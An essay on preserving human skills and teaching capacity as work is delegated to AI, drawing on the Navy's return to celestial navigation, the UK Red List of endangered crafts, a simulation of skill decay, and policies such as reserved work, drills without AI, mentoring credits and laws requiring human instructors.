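Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, then using the exact time and printed tables. The US Navy stopped training officers in it in 2006, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy restored the basics in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals.

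The Capital Gazette, a newspaper in Annapolis, reported that the academy's new instruction took about three hours. That is enough to explain the method, but accurate sights from a moving deck take practice. The Navy doesn't seem to have published figures on how well its officers can now take sights.

The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation for only a short time, so many serving officers had learned it before 2006. International rules also require officers on large merchant ships to learn it, and the US Merchant Marine Academy never stopped teaching it. The Navy could therefore bring the training back easily, which it could not have done if every fleet had dropped the subject for 40 years.

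### The Red List of Endangered Crafts

The Navy knew which skill it had dropped, but a country could lose many skills without anyone keeping track. In Britain, the charity Heritage Crafts grades traditional crafts by how likely they are to die out. Its *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* gives the results of the latest assessment, from May 2025, which covered 285 crafts.

| Grade | What it means | Crafts in 2025 |
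|---|---|---|
| Currently viable | Likely to reach the next generation, though not free of risk | 115 |
| Endangered | Enough craftspeople to pass the skill on, but serious concerns about the future | 93 |
| Critically endangered | At serious risk of dying out, for example because nobody is training | 72 |

The remaining five are presumably the crafts that had already died out in the UK.

Heritage Crafts looks at the number of craftspeople and trainees, the average age of practitioners and the opportunities to learn, as well as less measurable problems such as rising costs. IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025) reports that Heritage Crafts contacted more than 900 organisations and individuals to collect this information. The grades therefore depend partly on judgement and on what craftspeople report about themselves.

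A craft might have as many practitioners as it had ten years ago and still be close to disappearing, so it helps to track their ages as well as their number. *Heritage Crafts at Risk*, from the Museum of English Rural Life in Reading, notes that in some crafts the youngest practitioner may be in their 50s or 60s.

Publishing the list has sometimes brought in learners. After the first edition in 2017 listed the making of riddles (a kind of sieve) as extinct, two people came forward to revive it, and one persuaded the last maker to come out of retirement and train them. Heritage Crafts has also funded 79 projects since 2019 to help people practise or teach endangered crafts. No craft died out between the 2023 and 2025 editions, but nobody can tell how many would have without the list and the grants.

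### Reserving work for people

An employer could reserve a share of its work for people to do without AI. Park, Kim and Han simulated this with their model of capability and delegation. They set AI capability at 0.9, above their threshold for collapse, and again started the simulated people at a capability of about 0.8.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
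| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park, Kim and Han recommend reserving one working day in five (20%) and point out that this preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. But that baseline is a society that has lost nearly all its capability. Under the 20% rule, people still lose more than 60% of the capability they started with, which contradicts the paper's claim that the rule preserves most of it. Only the 40% rule keeps capability above 0.5, which the paper treats as the threshold for resilience.

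The paper puts the loss at about 20% of output on days without AI, or 4% of a week's output, but does not explain where the 20% comes from. If AI doubled what a worker produced, one day a week without it would reduce the week's output by 10%. Reserving work for people therefore loses more output as AI becomes more useful.

The simulation shows that reserving more work for people preserves more skill if they learn and forget as the model assumes. It can't show how much practice a nurse or a programmer needs, because nobody has measured the learning rate in either job. It also doesn't model teaching. A law firm could obey a 20% rule by having its partners draft one contract in five, which would keep the partners in practice without training anyone. To protect teaching capacity, the firm would have to give some of those contracts to juniors and pay partners to correct their drafts.

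### Exercises without AI

Occasional exercises take less time than reserving a day a week. The American aviation regulator already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. A hospital could similarly have staff work without the AI's help for one shift every three months, with extra staff present and the system still monitoring patients in the background.

An exercise on one shift every three months would cover under 2% of a nurse's shifts, and would probably do little to maintain skill. When Park, Kim and Han simulated random AI failures, capability rose only from 0.127 to 0.16 if the AI was unavailable 5% of the time, and to 0.346 if it was unavailable 25% of the time.

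The exercises would be more useful for finding gaps, such as a ward with no paper forms or only one nurse who remembers how to use them. The hospital could also use them to test teaching, by asking a nurse who has never trained anyone to teach a new recruit a task without AI. No published trial appears to have measured whether such exercises help people keep teaching.

### Paying people to train others

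Governments can pay employers or mentors to train novices, since employers have too little reason to train people whom rivals can hire. In 2019 the American state of Georgia introduced a tax credit that nurse practitioners could claim if they supervised students without other pay. The credit was $375 for each of the first three placements in a year and $750 for each of the next seven. A placement lasted at least 160 hours, so the credit came to at most about $2.30 an hour for the first three and $4.70 an hour for the rest. That may work as a thank-you, but it would not compensate a clinic for a mentor who sees fewer patients.

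Larger payments would attract more mentors but would also go to people who would have mentored anyway. Suppose 90 nurses already train novices and a payment of $1,000 each persuades another 10 to start. The government spends $100,000, or $10,000 for each extra mentor. It could pay only for novices who later pass a test without AI, though mentors might then choose the novices who are easiest to train.

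### Planning lessons during teacher training

The German study of maths teachers suggests that teachers learn how to teach their subject mostly during training. If so, colleges could require trainees to plan some lessons, mark the work and revise the plans before they see an AI's version. Qualified teachers could keep using AI.

In the English trial of ChatGPT, teachers who planned without it spent an extra 25 minutes a week on planning, which would add up to roughly 16 hours over a 39-week school year. That is a small amount of extra time for one year of training, though the benefit remains untested.

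### Requiring a human instructor

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that prohibits community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in a course. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a qualified person to teach each course, but allows that person to use AI to support their teaching. California passed a law in 2024 that requires the instructor of record at its community colleges to be a qualified person.

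These laws protect teaching posts better than they protect teaching skill. An instructor could let AI explain the subject, set the exercises and mark them, while doing just enough that AI is not the sole source of instruction. A union agreement could be more specific and require the instructor to spend a minimum number of hours explaining the subject and answering questions in person. But such agreements usually last only a few years, and the union might give up this requirement in the next one in exchange for higher pay.

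Colleges give up whatever they would have saved by replacing instructors with AI. Where no qualified instructor is available, students may also lose the course, so a good rule would make an exception for such cases. It is too early to tell whether either law has affected how much teaching people do.

### What to count in one trade

A government could fund all these measures without knowing whether it had enough teachers. It could find out cheaply by keeping counts like those in the Red List, but practitioners and trainees are not quite the right people to count, because many practitioners have never taught. This table shows four counts that would work better for the engineers who restart a power grid after a blackout. The figures are invented.

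| Count | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who can do the work without AI | 400 | 380 |
| Those who have trained someone in the last five years | 60 | 15 |
| Of these, how many are 55 or older | 45 | 12 |
| Time a novice needs without AI | 3 years | 4 years |

The number of engineers falls by only 5%, but if each mentor trains one novice at a time, the trade could train 20 new engineers a year in 2026 and fewer than four in 2036. Some of the other 365 engineers could become mentors if they are young enough, so the trade should record everyone's age.

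A licensing body could collect most of this information when engineers renew their licences. It would have to define training strictly, for example as teaching a novice until they pass a practical test. Otherwise, engineers might count an afternoon when a novice watched them work. The licensing body should also test a sample of engineers without AI, because people who rely on AI may overestimate what they can do alone.

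The time a novice needs to learn the work is the hardest to measure, since the only reliable way is to train a few novices without AI. If five novices each took a year longer that way, the trade would lose five years of work, but it would gain a current estimate of the training time, five people who can do the work unaided, and several mentors who have recently taught it.

### Deciding which skills to keep

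One objection is that maintaining every skill would be wasteful. People have given up many skills without regret, and time spent practising a skill that AI does better can't be spent on something else. Park, Kim and Han tested a version of this objection by adding a second skill to their model. When people in the model put the time AI saved them on one skill into the other, their average capability rose slightly. The gain disappeared once AI could do both.

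The objection is right about most skills, so a society has to choose which ones to protect. A skill deserves protection if people would need it sooner than they could relearn it. The table applies this test to six examples, using rough judgements about time.

| Skill | How soon people would need it | Time to relearn it | What to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charting on paper | Within hours | Hours, if someone can demonstrate it | Printed forms and occasional exercises |
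| Noticing that a patient is deteriorating | Within hours | Years | Regular practice and mentors on every ward |
| Restarting a power grid | Within hours | Years | A small group in each region that trains successors |
| Reviewing contracts | Within weeks | Years | Some juniors whose drafts a senior lawyer corrects |
| Training teachers | Within a few years | Perhaps decades | Experienced staff at several colleges |
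| Carving ships' figureheads | Perhaps never | Years | Whatever enthusiasts choose to keep up |

Nurses' judgement and the ability to restart a power grid most need protection, because they take years to learn and nobody could safely wait that long. Paper charting would also be needed urgently, but it is so quick to learn that a few people who know it and a stack of forms are enough. The crafts closest to dying out are not necessarily the ones a society would need in an emergency. Figurehead carving, for example, is on the Red List as critically endangered.

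Even then, the cost has to be reasonable. If a country has a 1% chance each year of needing engineers who can restart its grid without AI, paying $2 million a year to maintain such a group is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $200 million of damage when needed. A long national blackout could easily cost more than that. But the 1% is a guess, and if the true chance were one in 100,000, the group would have to prevent more than $200 billion of damage to justify the same spending.
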